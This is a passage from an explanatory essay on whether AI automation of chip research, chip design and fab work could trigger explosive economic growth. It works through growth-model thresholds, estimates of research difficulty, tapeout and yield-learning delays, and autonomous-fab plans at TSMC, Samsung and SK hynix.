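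Improvements in software and chips can together sustain accelerating growth, even if neither could alone. If an extra 1% of AI labour makes software 0.5% better and chips 0.6% better, it produces 1.1% more AI labour, which in turn produces 1.21%, and each round is larger than the last. For this to happen, f/β for software plus f/β for hardware must exceed 1. Judging the chip loop on its own can therefore be too pessimistic, because it may need only a small contribution from software to pass that threshold.

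### The condition for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues add two more links. Producing more goods and services brings in money to buy more chips, and progress in all other technologies makes the economy richer, which also pays for more chips. In their model, growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | share of the tasks in making goods and services that AI does | to be chosen |
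| fS | the same share for software research | to be chosen |
| fH | the same share for hardware research | to be chosen |
| fA | the same share for all other research | to be chosen |
| βS | diminishing returns to software research | 1 |
| βH | diminishing returns to hardware research | 0.2 |
| βA | diminishing returns to all other research | 3.1 |
| α | capital's share of income | 0.4 |
| 1 − α | labour's share of income | 0.6 |

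Each term shows how much new AI labour one route produces when AI labour rises by 1%. The software and hardware terms work as they did above. In the goods sector, 1% more AI labour raises output by fY percent once businesses have added matching machinery, and the extra output buys fY percent more chips. Through other research, 1% more AI labour improves general technology by fA/βA percent. Output rises by more than this, because some of the extra output goes into machines that raise output again. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the additional rise.

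With these values, each percentage point of automation has a weight of 1 in goods production, 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research and about 0.54 in other research. If AI automated only hardware research, it would need to do 20% of it to reach the threshold of 1, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. If it automated equal shares of software and hardware research, it would need to do about 17% of each, since their weights add up to 6. If it automated equal shares of all four, it would need to do only about 13% of each, since the weights add up to 7.54.

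These shares are surprisingly low, and growth changes well before the economy reaches them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the share of tasks that AI must do to double long-run growth at 8%. Growth therefore only doubles over most of the way to the threshold, and the rest of the acceleration comes in the last few percentage points. The column also says a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of one in the production of goods, but the condition itself gives a ratio of five. Ten is closer to the ratio between hardware research and other research, which is about nine.

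Crossing the threshold may not bring fast growth. If the sum is only slightly above 1, each round of the loop adds barely more than the one before, and the acceleration could take many decades, according to the column.

### What a share of research means

The low thresholds depend on how the model combines the work of AI and people. When AI does 20% of the tasks and its labour increases a millionfold, research effort rises about 16-fold, even though the people doing the other 80% are no faster. Under the 1/(1 − X) rule described earlier, in which no task can substitute for another, the same automation could raise research effort by at most 25%.

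Chip research probably lies between these extremes. AI that can simulate a circuit a million times may save engineers from building some prototypes, which makes up for part of the work it can't do. But someone still has to find out why a real wafer failed. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, and an extension of their model finds that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The thresholds of 13%, 17% and 20% come from the simpler version without bottlenecks, so a company's report that it had automated a fifth of its chip research would not by itself show that explosive growth had begun.

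The model also covers only part of what AI might do for research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that models of this type treat AI progress as more labour from each chip and leave out AI systems becoming more intelligent. He calls the result a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since developers could also work on intelligence. If ten better researchers can solve a problem that a thousand ordinary ones can't, a model that only counts researchers underestimates the feedback loop.

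### An explosion in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation reached a singularity, meaning that calculated output became infinite, within six years. In practice, something the equations leave out would stop the process earlier, so the six-year figure is when the model breaks down after a period of extremely fast growth.

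With these shares, software contributes 1 to the sum in the condition, hardware 0.25, goods 0.05 and other research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Complete automation of software research is enough by itself to reach the threshold of 1, and hardware research provides most of the margin above it. Without the 5% automation of hardware research, the sum would be 1.08.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about software. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would fall just below 1 and the same automation would produce no explosion. A βS of 1.5 corresponds to about 0.67, which is within Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's range for software of 0.4 to 3.6.

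Even full automation of software research is some way off, although AI companies report rapid progress towards it. The simulation also ignores bottlenecks, and the column calls it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. The simulation supports the claim that a small amount of automated chip research could matter a great deal once AI does nearly all the software research, but it is poor evidence for any particular date.

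### The model has no chip factories

The share fH covers research and design, not running a fab, where robots might carry wafers or repair an etching machine. Fab work counts as the production of goods. Automating one percentage point of goods production would have a fifth of the effect of automating one point of research and design, and chip factories are only a small part of the goods sector. The 20% threshold is therefore not the share of a chip factory that companies have to automate.

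The model also lets the economy buy chips with its output, just as it buys any other capital. If output doubles, the economy can buy twice as many chips without waiting for a new fab or more lithography machines. In the terms of the von Neumann model, the supply of every input to chipmaking expands as soon as there is money to pay for it.

Some recent evidence supports this assumption. The column cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Chip companies have thus kept up with an enormous increase in spending. They did so by expanding and by using more of their existing capacity for AI chips, and people did much of the work.

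Even the hardware-only threshold depends on fabs. A better design doesn't improve existing chips, so it produces no AI labour until fabs make the new chips and data centres install them. The threshold is the point at which the feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate, assuming manufacturing keeps pace.

### Where the figure for chips comes from

Hardware research has by far the largest weight in the condition because βH is so low. The value of βH comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. For semiconductors, the paper uses Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It treats this as constant growth of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring each year's rate.

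Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold over the period, or about 7% a year, while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate. Each researcher therefore achieved about one eighteenth as much, measured by the percentage improvement in chips.

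β is low for chips despite the steep decline in research productivity, because β compares that decline with how much the technology advanced. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so βH is 7/35, or 0.2. Chips got harder to improve over time because so many people were improving them so fast. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology improved by only about 1.5%, which gives a β of more than 3. The 3.1 that Davidson and colleagues use for other research is from the journal version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020); the 2017 version has 3.4.

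The estimate of βH depends on which companies' research is counted. A narrower measure of semiconductor research rises only eightfold and gives a βH of about 0.14, while a broader one rises 26-fold and gives about 0.22. Intel's research alone gives 0.39, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the estimated total in 1971, so its growth reflects the company's rise more than what the technology required. On this evidence, 0.2 is a fair summary of the period.

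It is less certain that 0.2 is the right number for the model. The relevant measure for AI is calculations per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues counted transistors on central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Most AI now runs on other kinds of chips, and the data end in 2014.

Chips were already helping to design chips during those decades, but Bloom and colleagues had no reason to count this help as research effort. They note that help from other fields would appear as higher research productivity, which strengthens their finding that productivity fell. For the explosion condition, however, uncounted help makes βH look too low. If design software did the equivalent of, say, 10% of the research and its power grew by 35% a year, total effort would have grown by about 10% a year instead of 7%, and βH would be about 0.28.

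### When transistors stop shrinking so easily

For most of the period behind the estimate, chipmakers could fit more transistors on a chip by making them smaller. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, reports that shrinking transistors now achieves less, citing work by Davies and Sankaralingam on transformers, the type of program behind current language models. Moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing, a step of three generations, speeds up transformers by at most 2.9 times, compared with the eight times Moore's Law would have predicted.

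Eightfold is three doublings and 2.9-fold is about one and a half. If chips now gained only half as many doublings from the same growth in research, βH would be about 0.4 instead of 0.2. The next table shows how the thresholds depend on βH, with the other values unchanged.

| βH | Hardware research alone | Software and hardware research | Every sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 14% | 12% | 10% |
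| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 28% |

Doubling βH doubles the threshold for hardware research alone but raises the threshold for the whole economy by only 50%. Even if chips became as hard to improve as software, AI would need to do only 28% of all tasks. Moore's Law alone is therefore not enough to reject the model's conclusion, which depends more on how easily AI labour is assumed to make up for missing human labour.

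Chips can also be improved without making transistors smaller. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, specialised designs made with 12-nanometre technology can outperform general-purpose designs made with 7-nanometre technology. The specialised designs are up to 2.5 times as fast at running AI models, 2.2 times as fast at training them, and seven times as power-efficient. The paper concludes that improving architecture, the overall plan of a chip, now offers higher returns than improving manufacturing processes.

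Improving chip architecture would suit AI well, because the work is done on computers. But some of the gain from better architecture comes from replacing general-purpose chips with specialised ones, which a company can do only once for each kind of work. βH depends on whether further architectural ideas can replace the steady doublings of the past, which is unknown.

### Research that can't all happen at once

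Even with the right value of βH, there may be a limit to how fast a very large number of AI researchers could make progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, compares research with production. Twice as many factories can always make twice as many goods by repeating the same work, but when two research teams do the same work, they produce the same idea, and the second copy is nearly worthless.

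Economists have long allowed for some duplication by assuming that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. Bloom and colleagues tested one version of this assumption and estimated that research productivity for chips fell by 5.1% a year, compared with 6.8% without the adjustment. The adjustment makes no difference to the explosion condition, which depends on the ratio of progress to growth in research. That ratio was about five to one, and it already reflects any regular duplication, because duplication would have slowed the progress in the historical record.

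Trammell goes further. In the usual models, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed, which he thinks is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements over several rounds. He argues that, at any moment, existing tools limit how much research effort can be useful. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise this limit by letting engineers test many changes at the same time.

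The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises compared with the number of AI researchers. If it rises at least as fast, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks the limit has seldom mattered because research teams grew slowly enough for tools and organisation to keep up, but AI researchers might multiply far faster.

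He writes mainly about AI research, where one difficulty is that each step of an experiment may depend on the result of an earlier one. Chip research adds the time needed to make something physical. When designers finish a chip, they send the design to a fab, a step known as tapeout. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* gives a tapeout cycle of three to four months for 12-nanometre technology and six to nine months for 3-nanometre. A problem that takes ten cycles in a row to solve would therefore take at least two and a half years with the older technology and five with the newer one. A million AI researchers might need fewer cycles, because they could choose better experiments and try more variants in each one, but they would still have to wait for the fab to make each wafer before they could see the results.

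Simulation can replace some of these cycles, especially in architecture, where designers can estimate a chip's speed without building it. It is less useful for a new material or manufacturing process, because building an accurate simulator would require the knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide. Process research is therefore likely to reach Trammell's limit sooner than circuit design.

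AI labour also can't directly replace the part of the research budget spent on physical experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put human thinking at 60% of the total. If the other 40% stayed fixed while AI did all of the thinking, fH would be 0.6 and the hardware term would be 0.6/0.2 = 3, still three times the threshold. The cost of experiments is therefore a smaller problem for the argument than the time they take, which the condition leaves out.

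Ord proves that output can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. A minimum generation time therefore prevents output from becoming infinite by any date. Suppose a new generation of chips appears every three years, and each improves on the one before by a larger factor: two, then four, then eight, then 16. Chips would be 1,024 times better after 12 years and the growth rate would keep rising, but their quality would never become infinite. If the first generation took three years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six years.

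Because a fab takes time to make a wafer, Ord's result rules out a literal singularity driven by chips. It still allows faster-than-exponential growth, which could have equally large economic consequences. But it makes forecasts such as the six-year simulation less reliable, because equations without a generation time become unrealistic just when they predict the fastest growth.

Trammell doesn't claim that his limit will prevent an explosion, and he expects some changes to counteract it. AI systems can share results without years of training, which may bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, and each system may also get better at choosing which research to pursue. He suggests measuring the limit by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and observing when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this for AI research, and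 chip research would be harder to test because each round takes months.

### What AI already does in chip design

The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place the large blocks of a chip, such as memory. The blocks need short connections between them, but crowding them together leaves no room for the wiring. AlphaChip places one block at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns from many attempts. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has used it in designing several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

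Other specialists disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that commercial software and a much older technique, simulated annealing, generally did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps mainly those that improve it. Igor Markov, who works for the design software company Synopsys, published a critique in 2024 that also questioned how Google had reported its experiments.

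Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had tested a weakened version of the system. They said that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained it on other chips, as intended, and had used much less computing power. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, did not retract it but added an addendum.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Google wants credit for the method and Synopsys sells competing software. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful inside the company, but doesn't show that it beats the best alternative, which outsiders can't check without Google's chips and data. Even if Google is right, AlphaChip speeds up only one step of design. The loop depends on how much sooner a better chip arrives, and faster placement saves little time if engineers then spend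 months checking the design.

In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for TPUs, the chips that its own language model runs on. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, according to Google's technical report, so the gain over existing tools was close to zero.

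Newer systems combine several steps, using AI agents that write circuit descriptions as code, run tests and repair the errors they find. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a review of how hardware development became faster, concludes that agent benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 show progress in generating, repairing and verifying designs, and in carrying them through several stages. It does not consider productivity in long-term maintenance or the delivery of working silicon to be established. A benchmark can check within minutes whether a circuit passes its tests, but a company finds out much later whether the tests missed something.

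*Between Spark and Silicon* also warns against asking how many times faster hardware development has become over the past forty years. Chips are far more complicated now, and the teams and standards have changed, so there is no fixed task to compare. Claims about AI have the same problem. If a company completes a chip in half the time with AI, the chip may also have been simpler or the team more experienced, and companies rarely build the same chip twice to find out.

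Investors are funding start-ups that aim to automate chip design. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, which launched publicly in December 2025 to use AI to design the chips that run AI. Within about two months it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Cognichip, which launched publicly in May 2025, claims that its AI could halve the time it takes to develop a chip and cut the cost by three quarters. Those figures are the company's goals for its own product. The funding reflects investors' hopes, and neither firm has published a controlled comparison that would support such savings.

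Chip research involves a lot of routine work. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on the future of silicon research, reports that research students often complain that chip projects are mostly engineering, such as physical layout, verification and getting design tools to work together, with little research. AI could do more of the engineering and leave students more time for ideas. The paper adds that students who don't understand the underlying steps won't be able to direct AI agents, and recommends that they learn the complete process before automating it.

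If most design work is of this kind, AI could reach a 20% share of it quite soon. That would still leave fH well below 20%, because the research effort behind βH includes developing manufacturing processes and equipment as well as designing circuits. If circuit design made up half of hardware research, for example, AI would have to do 40% of the design work to reach the threshold without any contribution from software. Even perfect automated circuit design wouldn't produce a better photoresist, which engineers need a fab to test.

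## More chips: what people still do in a chip factory

Fabs still need people, but workers in advanced fabs rarely handle the wafers. Software and machines do most of the routine work, while people repair the machines, find out why chips fail and bring new manufacturing processes up to an acceptable yield. Chip production will depend on people until AI and robots take over those jobs too.

### A wafer's route through the fab

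Wafers travel in lots, typically of 25, inside a sealed box. A program called the manufacturing execution system holds the list of steps for every lot and picks the next machine. Small vehicles hanging from rails under the ceiling take the box there.

Before the machine starts, software checks that it is approved for the product, that its settings match a stored list, and that recent test wafers had the right film thickness and no stray particles. The software then loads the recipe, the instructions for that step. Two recipe names can differ by a single character, so a person choosing between them all day would eventually pick the wrong one.

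If a film measures too thick, the fab has to find out whether the film or the measurement is wrong. One fab engineer estimates that the lot is delayed about two hours if software orders a second measurement automatically, and about four if a person has to order it.

Fabs also use measurements to adjust how machines treat the wafers. SEMI (2023), the chip industry's trade association, describes a fab that, about twenty years earlier, measured how thick the layers were after polishing and adjusted the polishing time to hit the target. Engineers call this advanced process control. TSMC now uses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps for this purpose, according to NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the software. For a delicate step, a fab can process three wafers of a lot first, measure them, and correct the recipe for the other 22.

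People step in when something unusual happens. If a wafer breaks inside a machine, the best systems inspect the rest of the lot for fragments and decide whether to clean it. In other fabs, the lot waits for an engineer. If chips fail the electrical tests near the end of the line, engineers search the machine readings and repair records for the cause. A fab with 1,000 machines that each report 250 signals could easily collect 1,000 terabytes of readings a year, most of which nobody looks at.

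| Job | What software and machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | carry boxes between machines | repair the vehicles and rails |
| Dispatching | choose the next machine and check its settings | set priorities and sort out exceptions |
| Process control | adjust each step using measurements | decide what to measure and how to respond |
| Inspection | find and classify defects | judge unfamiliar defects |
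| Maintenance | warn that a part is due or failing | open the machine, clean it and replace parts |
| Fault diagnosis | flag unusual readings | find the cause and test a remedy |
| New processes | run the experimental wafers | choose the experiments and approve changes |

All of this takes months. Based on the tapeout cycles mentioned earlier, a wafer spends at most about 17 weeks in the fab at 12 nanometres and 39 weeks at 3 nanometres. Much of that time can be waiting, so better scheduling could shorten it.

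Shortening the time wafers spend in a fab doesn't by itself raise the fab's output permanently. If a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and each takes 100 days, 100,000 wafers are in progress at any time. Cutting the time to 80 days lets the fab finish an extra 20,000 wafers as the queues shrink. After that it still finishes 1,000 a day, because its slowest group of machines is no faster. The lasting benefit is that engineers see the results of their experiments 20 days sooner.

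### Why repairs stayed manual

Moving wafers suited automation early because the boxes are identical, the routes are fixed, and each movement repeats millions of times. People also shed particles that ruin chips, and a full box of 300-millimetre wafers, which fabs began to adopt around 2000, is heavy to carry all day. Automated process control could start with a simple rule that linked one measurement to one setting, then expand.

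Repairs are much less repetitive. A technician who opens a machine to fix a faulty wafer lift might find one part sticking and replace its two neighbours as well, because reopening the machine later would cost more than the parts. That decision depends on what the technician sees and feels inside the machine, and the sensors may have recorded none of it. Mistakes are also expensive. Two seals can look almost the same, and fitting the wrong one could damage the machine or contaminate every wafer that passes through it. After a repair, the fab runs test wafers before returning the machine to production.

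Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip factories on 1 September 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team will probably start with equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers do now. It is still working out where the robots will travel and work, and how to store parts for them. Parts sit in different places on different machines and the procedures vary, so Samsung has to standardise the work before robots can do it.

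In 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research launched Dextro, a robot that does part of this work by installing, fastening and cleaning parts that wear out. It handles repetitive tasks, leaving people to deal with unexpected faults.

An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs should be faster to automate than the unpredictable places where general-purpose humanoid robots have to work, because a fab's routes, equipment and working conditions are fixed. Maintenance would be easier for robots if chipmakers and their suppliers designed the machines for them, with every part within reach of a standard arm, but the machines already in fabs would keep their old layout for years.

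### How much of a chip's price is labour

TSMC's figures give a rough limit on what a foundry could save by removing its workers. The company employs more than 90,000 people, whose pay and benefits average about $136,000 a year (TaiwanPlus, *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*), or about $12 billion in total. In 2025, according to its accounts, TSMC had revenue of 3,809 billion Taiwan dollars and spent 1,528 billion making the products it sold (its cost of revenue). The table converts these amounts at 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. It also divides them by TSMC's yearly capacity, given in its annual report as at least 17 million wafers, counting smaller wafers by area.

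| TSMC, 2025 | Total | Per wafer of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $123 billion | $7,200 |
| Cost of revenue | $49 billion | $2,900 |
| Pay and benefits, all staff | $12 billion | $720 |

TSMC has about one employee for every 190 wafers it can make in a year, and it spends about a tenth of its revenue on staff. If it replaced all its employees with machines that cost nothing and passed the entire saving on to customers, its prices would fall by about 10%.

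Automating only the factory floor would save much less, since the $12 billion also includes pay for researchers, managers and sales staff, and a share of the profits. If half the employees were production workers who cost $40,000 each, their pay would total $1.8 billion, or about 1.5% of revenue. This split is invented, but TaiwanPlus reports that production workers in Taiwan earn just over $30,000 on average, so their real share is probably a low single-digit percentage of revenue. But the payroll leaves out contractors and suppliers' technicians, whose work appears in the accounts as bills from other companies.

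Buyers of finished AI chips would notice even less, because they also pay for design, memory and packaging. If TSMC's wafer made up a fifth of the price of a finished chip, cutting the wafer's price by 10% would make the chip 2% cheaper. TSMC might also keep the saving. It earned about 60 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales in 2025, so its prices depend much more on competition than on wages.

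Automating a fab saves its workers' wages only once. If removing every salary at TSMC cut chip prices by 10%, the same money would buy 11% more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every seven months, so it grows by 11% in about a month. The saving would therefore bring forward the growth of compute by about a month without changing the growth rate.

Labour matters far more as a limit on the number of chips than as a part of their price. To grow by the five orders of magnitude that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider possible without energy from space, TSMC would need nine billion employees at today's ratio of staff to wafers, which is more than the world's population. Even a hundredfold expansion would take nine million. Fabs can't multiply on the scale that the production loop requires unless almost all of the work is automated.

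The shortage of workers is easier to solve over the next few years. Courses for new technicians can take as little as eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years. A leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build, so a company that plans ahead can train its technicians during construction. Experienced process engineers take longer to replace.

### Autonomous fabs by 2030

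SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, aims to have an autonomous fab by 2030. At an Nvidia conference in March, its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said that manufacturing can't expand as fast as demand for AI, and that new fabs take a long time to build and bring up to full production (The Korea Times, 2026). He presented the plan as a way to get more out of the fabs SK hynix already has, rather than to save wages.

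SK hynix describes an autonomous fab as one that learns and makes decisions by itself, which should shorten the step from design to mass production, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 추진* (2026). The company says AI based on its engineers' experience has already cut the time for maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. It expects smarter transport and robots to reduce its stock of spare parts by about 30%. The robots would also supply parts, handle chemicals and help maintain equipment, according to 김's report from the same event, *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진* (2026).

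Samsung's goal sounds more ambitious. The company promises to turn all its factories, including those that make phones and appliances, into AI-driven factories by 2030 (Zawya, *Samsung Electronics announces strategy to transition global manufacturing into 'AI-Driven Factories'*). Korean industry sources say it aims to make its chip fabs "100% unmanned" by the same year (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다*).

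At the Nvidia conference, Samsung presented software in which one AI agent receives an alarm, others diagnose the machine, and the system then starts the response. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) also describes a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a humanoid robot that inspects the equipment. Samsung's executive said that the system cuts the time to recover from a stoppage to about a third. If the machine that limits a fab's output was down 10% of the time, and all of that downtime fell by two thirds, the machine would run 96.7% of the time instead of 90%, which would give a one-time increase in output of 7%.

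The humanoid robots were planned for the future, and six months later Samsung's new robot team was still working out where its robots should drive. Four years is very little time to get from there to a fab with no people. The 2030 date is a poor basis for forecasting the production loop until Samsung shows robots doing unplanned repairs in a working fab.

TSMC has published a narrower set of results through NVIDIA. It uses AI to classify defects a few nanometres across and says that faster scheduling has improved productivity, but doesn't quantify the gain. It is also exploring FabTwin, a virtual fab for comparing equipment layouts before installing anything. The announcement contains no date for a TSMC fab without people.

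| Company | Target | Meaning of autonomy | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 2030 | the fab learns and makes its own decisions | over 50% less time for maintenance and defect analysis |
| Samsung | 2030 | software runs the fab; industry sources speak of no people at all | recovery time cut to about a third; robots at an early stage |
| TSMC | none announced | AI tools for particular jobs | better defect detection and scheduling; virtual fab under study |

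All three companies are working on digital twins, virtual copies of a fab in which engineers can try changes without stopping production. Buntz (2026) reports in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* that SK Telecom, which belongs to the same group as SK hynix, has built a twin of SK hynix's fabs and that commercial use will follow in stages. A twin can show that a new layout would cause traffic jams among the overhead vehicles, but it can't do physical repairs such as replacing a worn seal.

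These results come from the chipmakers and from Nvidia, which sells them the computers. None of the percentages measures how many people a fab still employs. If engineers diagnose faults in half the time, a company could employ half as many engineers or have the same number look after twice as many machines. The second is more likely while demand exceeds supply.

An unmanned fab could also depend on people elsewhere. Samsung now shares some of its process data with more than 60 partner firms, mostly equipment suppliers. According to the Taiwanese news report *罷工風波後釜底抽薪？* (cnyes), their technicians until recently had to come to the fab because Samsung wouldn't let sensitive equipment leave it. With live data, they can diagnose faults from their own offices. This reduces the direct labour in the fab, but much of the total labour remains because the same experts still diagnose the faults.

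### Computing the patterns on the masks

The features on a leading-edge chip are so small that light blurs them as it passes through the mask. Engineers have to distort the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image comes out right. Calculating these distortions, which is called computational lithography, already takes enormous amounts of compute, and NVIDIA describes it as the heaviest computing load in chip manufacturing.

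Samsung and TSMC have moved at least part of this calculation to graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that also runs most AI. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain in performance. TSMC reports a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or turnaround time over ordinary processors with the same cost of ownership. The two figures are hard to compare, because a 20-fold gain in speed saves little money if the new computers cost nearly 20 times as much. TSMC's figure accounts for cost, so it is the better guide to what GPUs are worth here.

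Using chips to calculate masks is a direct case of chips helping to make chips, but its effect on supply is small. If the calculations took two weeks of a six-month cycle, doing them instantly would shorten the cycle by about 8%, and the fab would still process the same number of wafers a day. Computers already did this work, so faster ones replace few people.

### Learning from real wafers

An engineer who builds AI models for a chip factory in the United States argues that even very capable AI would not speed up chip production much. He imagines AI that does all office work ten times as fast as people, and then adds working humanoid robots. He expects growth in leading-edge capacity to rise from about 14% a year to 17–18%. After three years, capacity would be 59–65% larger, compared with 48% without the AI.

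His argument rests on the scarcity of equipment, especially lithography machines, the time it takes to build a fab, and the difficulty of achieving good yield. A leading-edge process has thousands of steps that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Some faults don't show up in the sensor data, and others appear only when a fab makes 1,000 wafers a day. Engineers find these problems by running wafers, studying the failures, changing the process and running more. At the leading edge this has usually taken one to two years.

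He calls his growth figures a guess based on experience, and they cover only two or three years. Robots would have little time in that period to expand the factories that make chip equipment, so his estimate doesn't rule out faster growth later. His account of yield is more reliable, because he does that work himself and because the delay comes from the wafers as well as the people.

Perfect yield would not sustain growth. A fab that gets working chips from 70% of its wafers' area could increase its output by at most 43% without processing more wafers. However, AI could make each new process productive sooner.

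Suppose a new process takes six rounds of experiments, one after another. In each round, the wafers spend two months in the fab, and engineers then take a month to study the results and choose the next changes.

| Change | Months per round | Rounds | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Half as many wafers in each round | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Instant analysis | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Instant analysis and half as many rounds | 2 | 3 | 6 |

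In this example, AI could cut the delay by two thirds without making any machine faster, a much larger effect than you would expect from the engineer's growth figures. A real fab overlaps its experiments and can split a 25-wafer lot among several versions of a step, so its work doesn't divide into rounds as neatly as it does here.

Some evidence suggests that better models reduce the number of wafers needed to develop a material. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Laura Matz of the materials company Merck KGaA gives an initial estimate that its algorithms could halve that number. She expects this to speed up development. It would if the company needed fewer rounds of testing, but smaller rounds would mainly save money and free some machine time. Matz also says that nobody can be sure a new material works until a fab has fully processed it.

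Lam Research's approach aims more directly to reduce the number of rounds. It builds a virtual version of the process so that engineers can work on several causes of failure at once. Lam sells this software, and the article includes no measured comparison of how long a new process took to reach good yield with and without it.

SK hynix has trained AI models to predict how etching will shape a chip. Its etching processes have at least five stages, and five stages with ten possible settings each would give 100,000 combinations. A fab could never test them all, but a fast model can rule out most of them. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026) reported in November that SK hynix intends to use its models to reduce the number of test wafers.

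SK hynix's team leader also said the main difficulty is that new equipment and materials arrive with every year's products, which leaves less time than in other industries to make a model accurate. The company trains the etching model on a small amount of data to reproduce the results of a conventional simulation, then uses the model to generate more data. Such a model can be much faster than the simulation, but it will repeat the simulation's mistakes until someone corrects it with data from real wafers.

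SK hynix is also spending heavily on tests with real wafers. Its Trinity Fab, a $654 million test line due to open in May 2027, will let Korean suppliers try their products under production conditions (Dina 2026, *Trinity Fab*). If SK hynix expected simulation to replace such tests soon, it would have little reason to build the line. So better models weaken the engineer's argument about yield but don't refute it.

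### A fab can learn faster and still need workers

Faster learning and production without labour are separate achievements. AI could diagnose every fault in seconds while hundreds of technicians still replaced the parts. Robots could run a fab with nobody inside, using a ten-year-old process that no longer improved. SK hynix's definition of autonomy includes both self-management and a quicker start to mass production, so the company could make great progress on one and little on the other.

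The chip production loop mainly needs production without labour. It can grow by copying a process that already has a good yield. Intel has long used Copy Exactly to transfer a working process to another fab with as few changes as possible. Setting up the new fab still involves installing machines, proving that they match the originals and removing sources of contamination, but it doesn't require discovering the process again. Slow yield learning would delay each copy by some months, but the number of fabs could still grow.

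The chip technology loop depends much more on learning, because every new generation of chips brings unfamiliar steps and new causes of failure. If a company introduced a new process every two years and each took 18 months to reach good yield, it would reach that point only six months before the next one arrived. Cutting the 18 months to six would give customers better chips a year earlier, even if people still did all the repairs.

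## The supply chain behind the factory

A company that copies a working fab needs a second set of everything inside it, nearly all of which is made by other industries. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*, equipment accounts for about 35% of the cost of production over a fab's lifetime, materials such as wafers and gases for 25%, and utilities and construction for 10–15% each. Maintenance and labour make up the remaining 10–20%, so 80–90% of the money goes to suppliers, all of whom employ people.

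### Building one lithography machine

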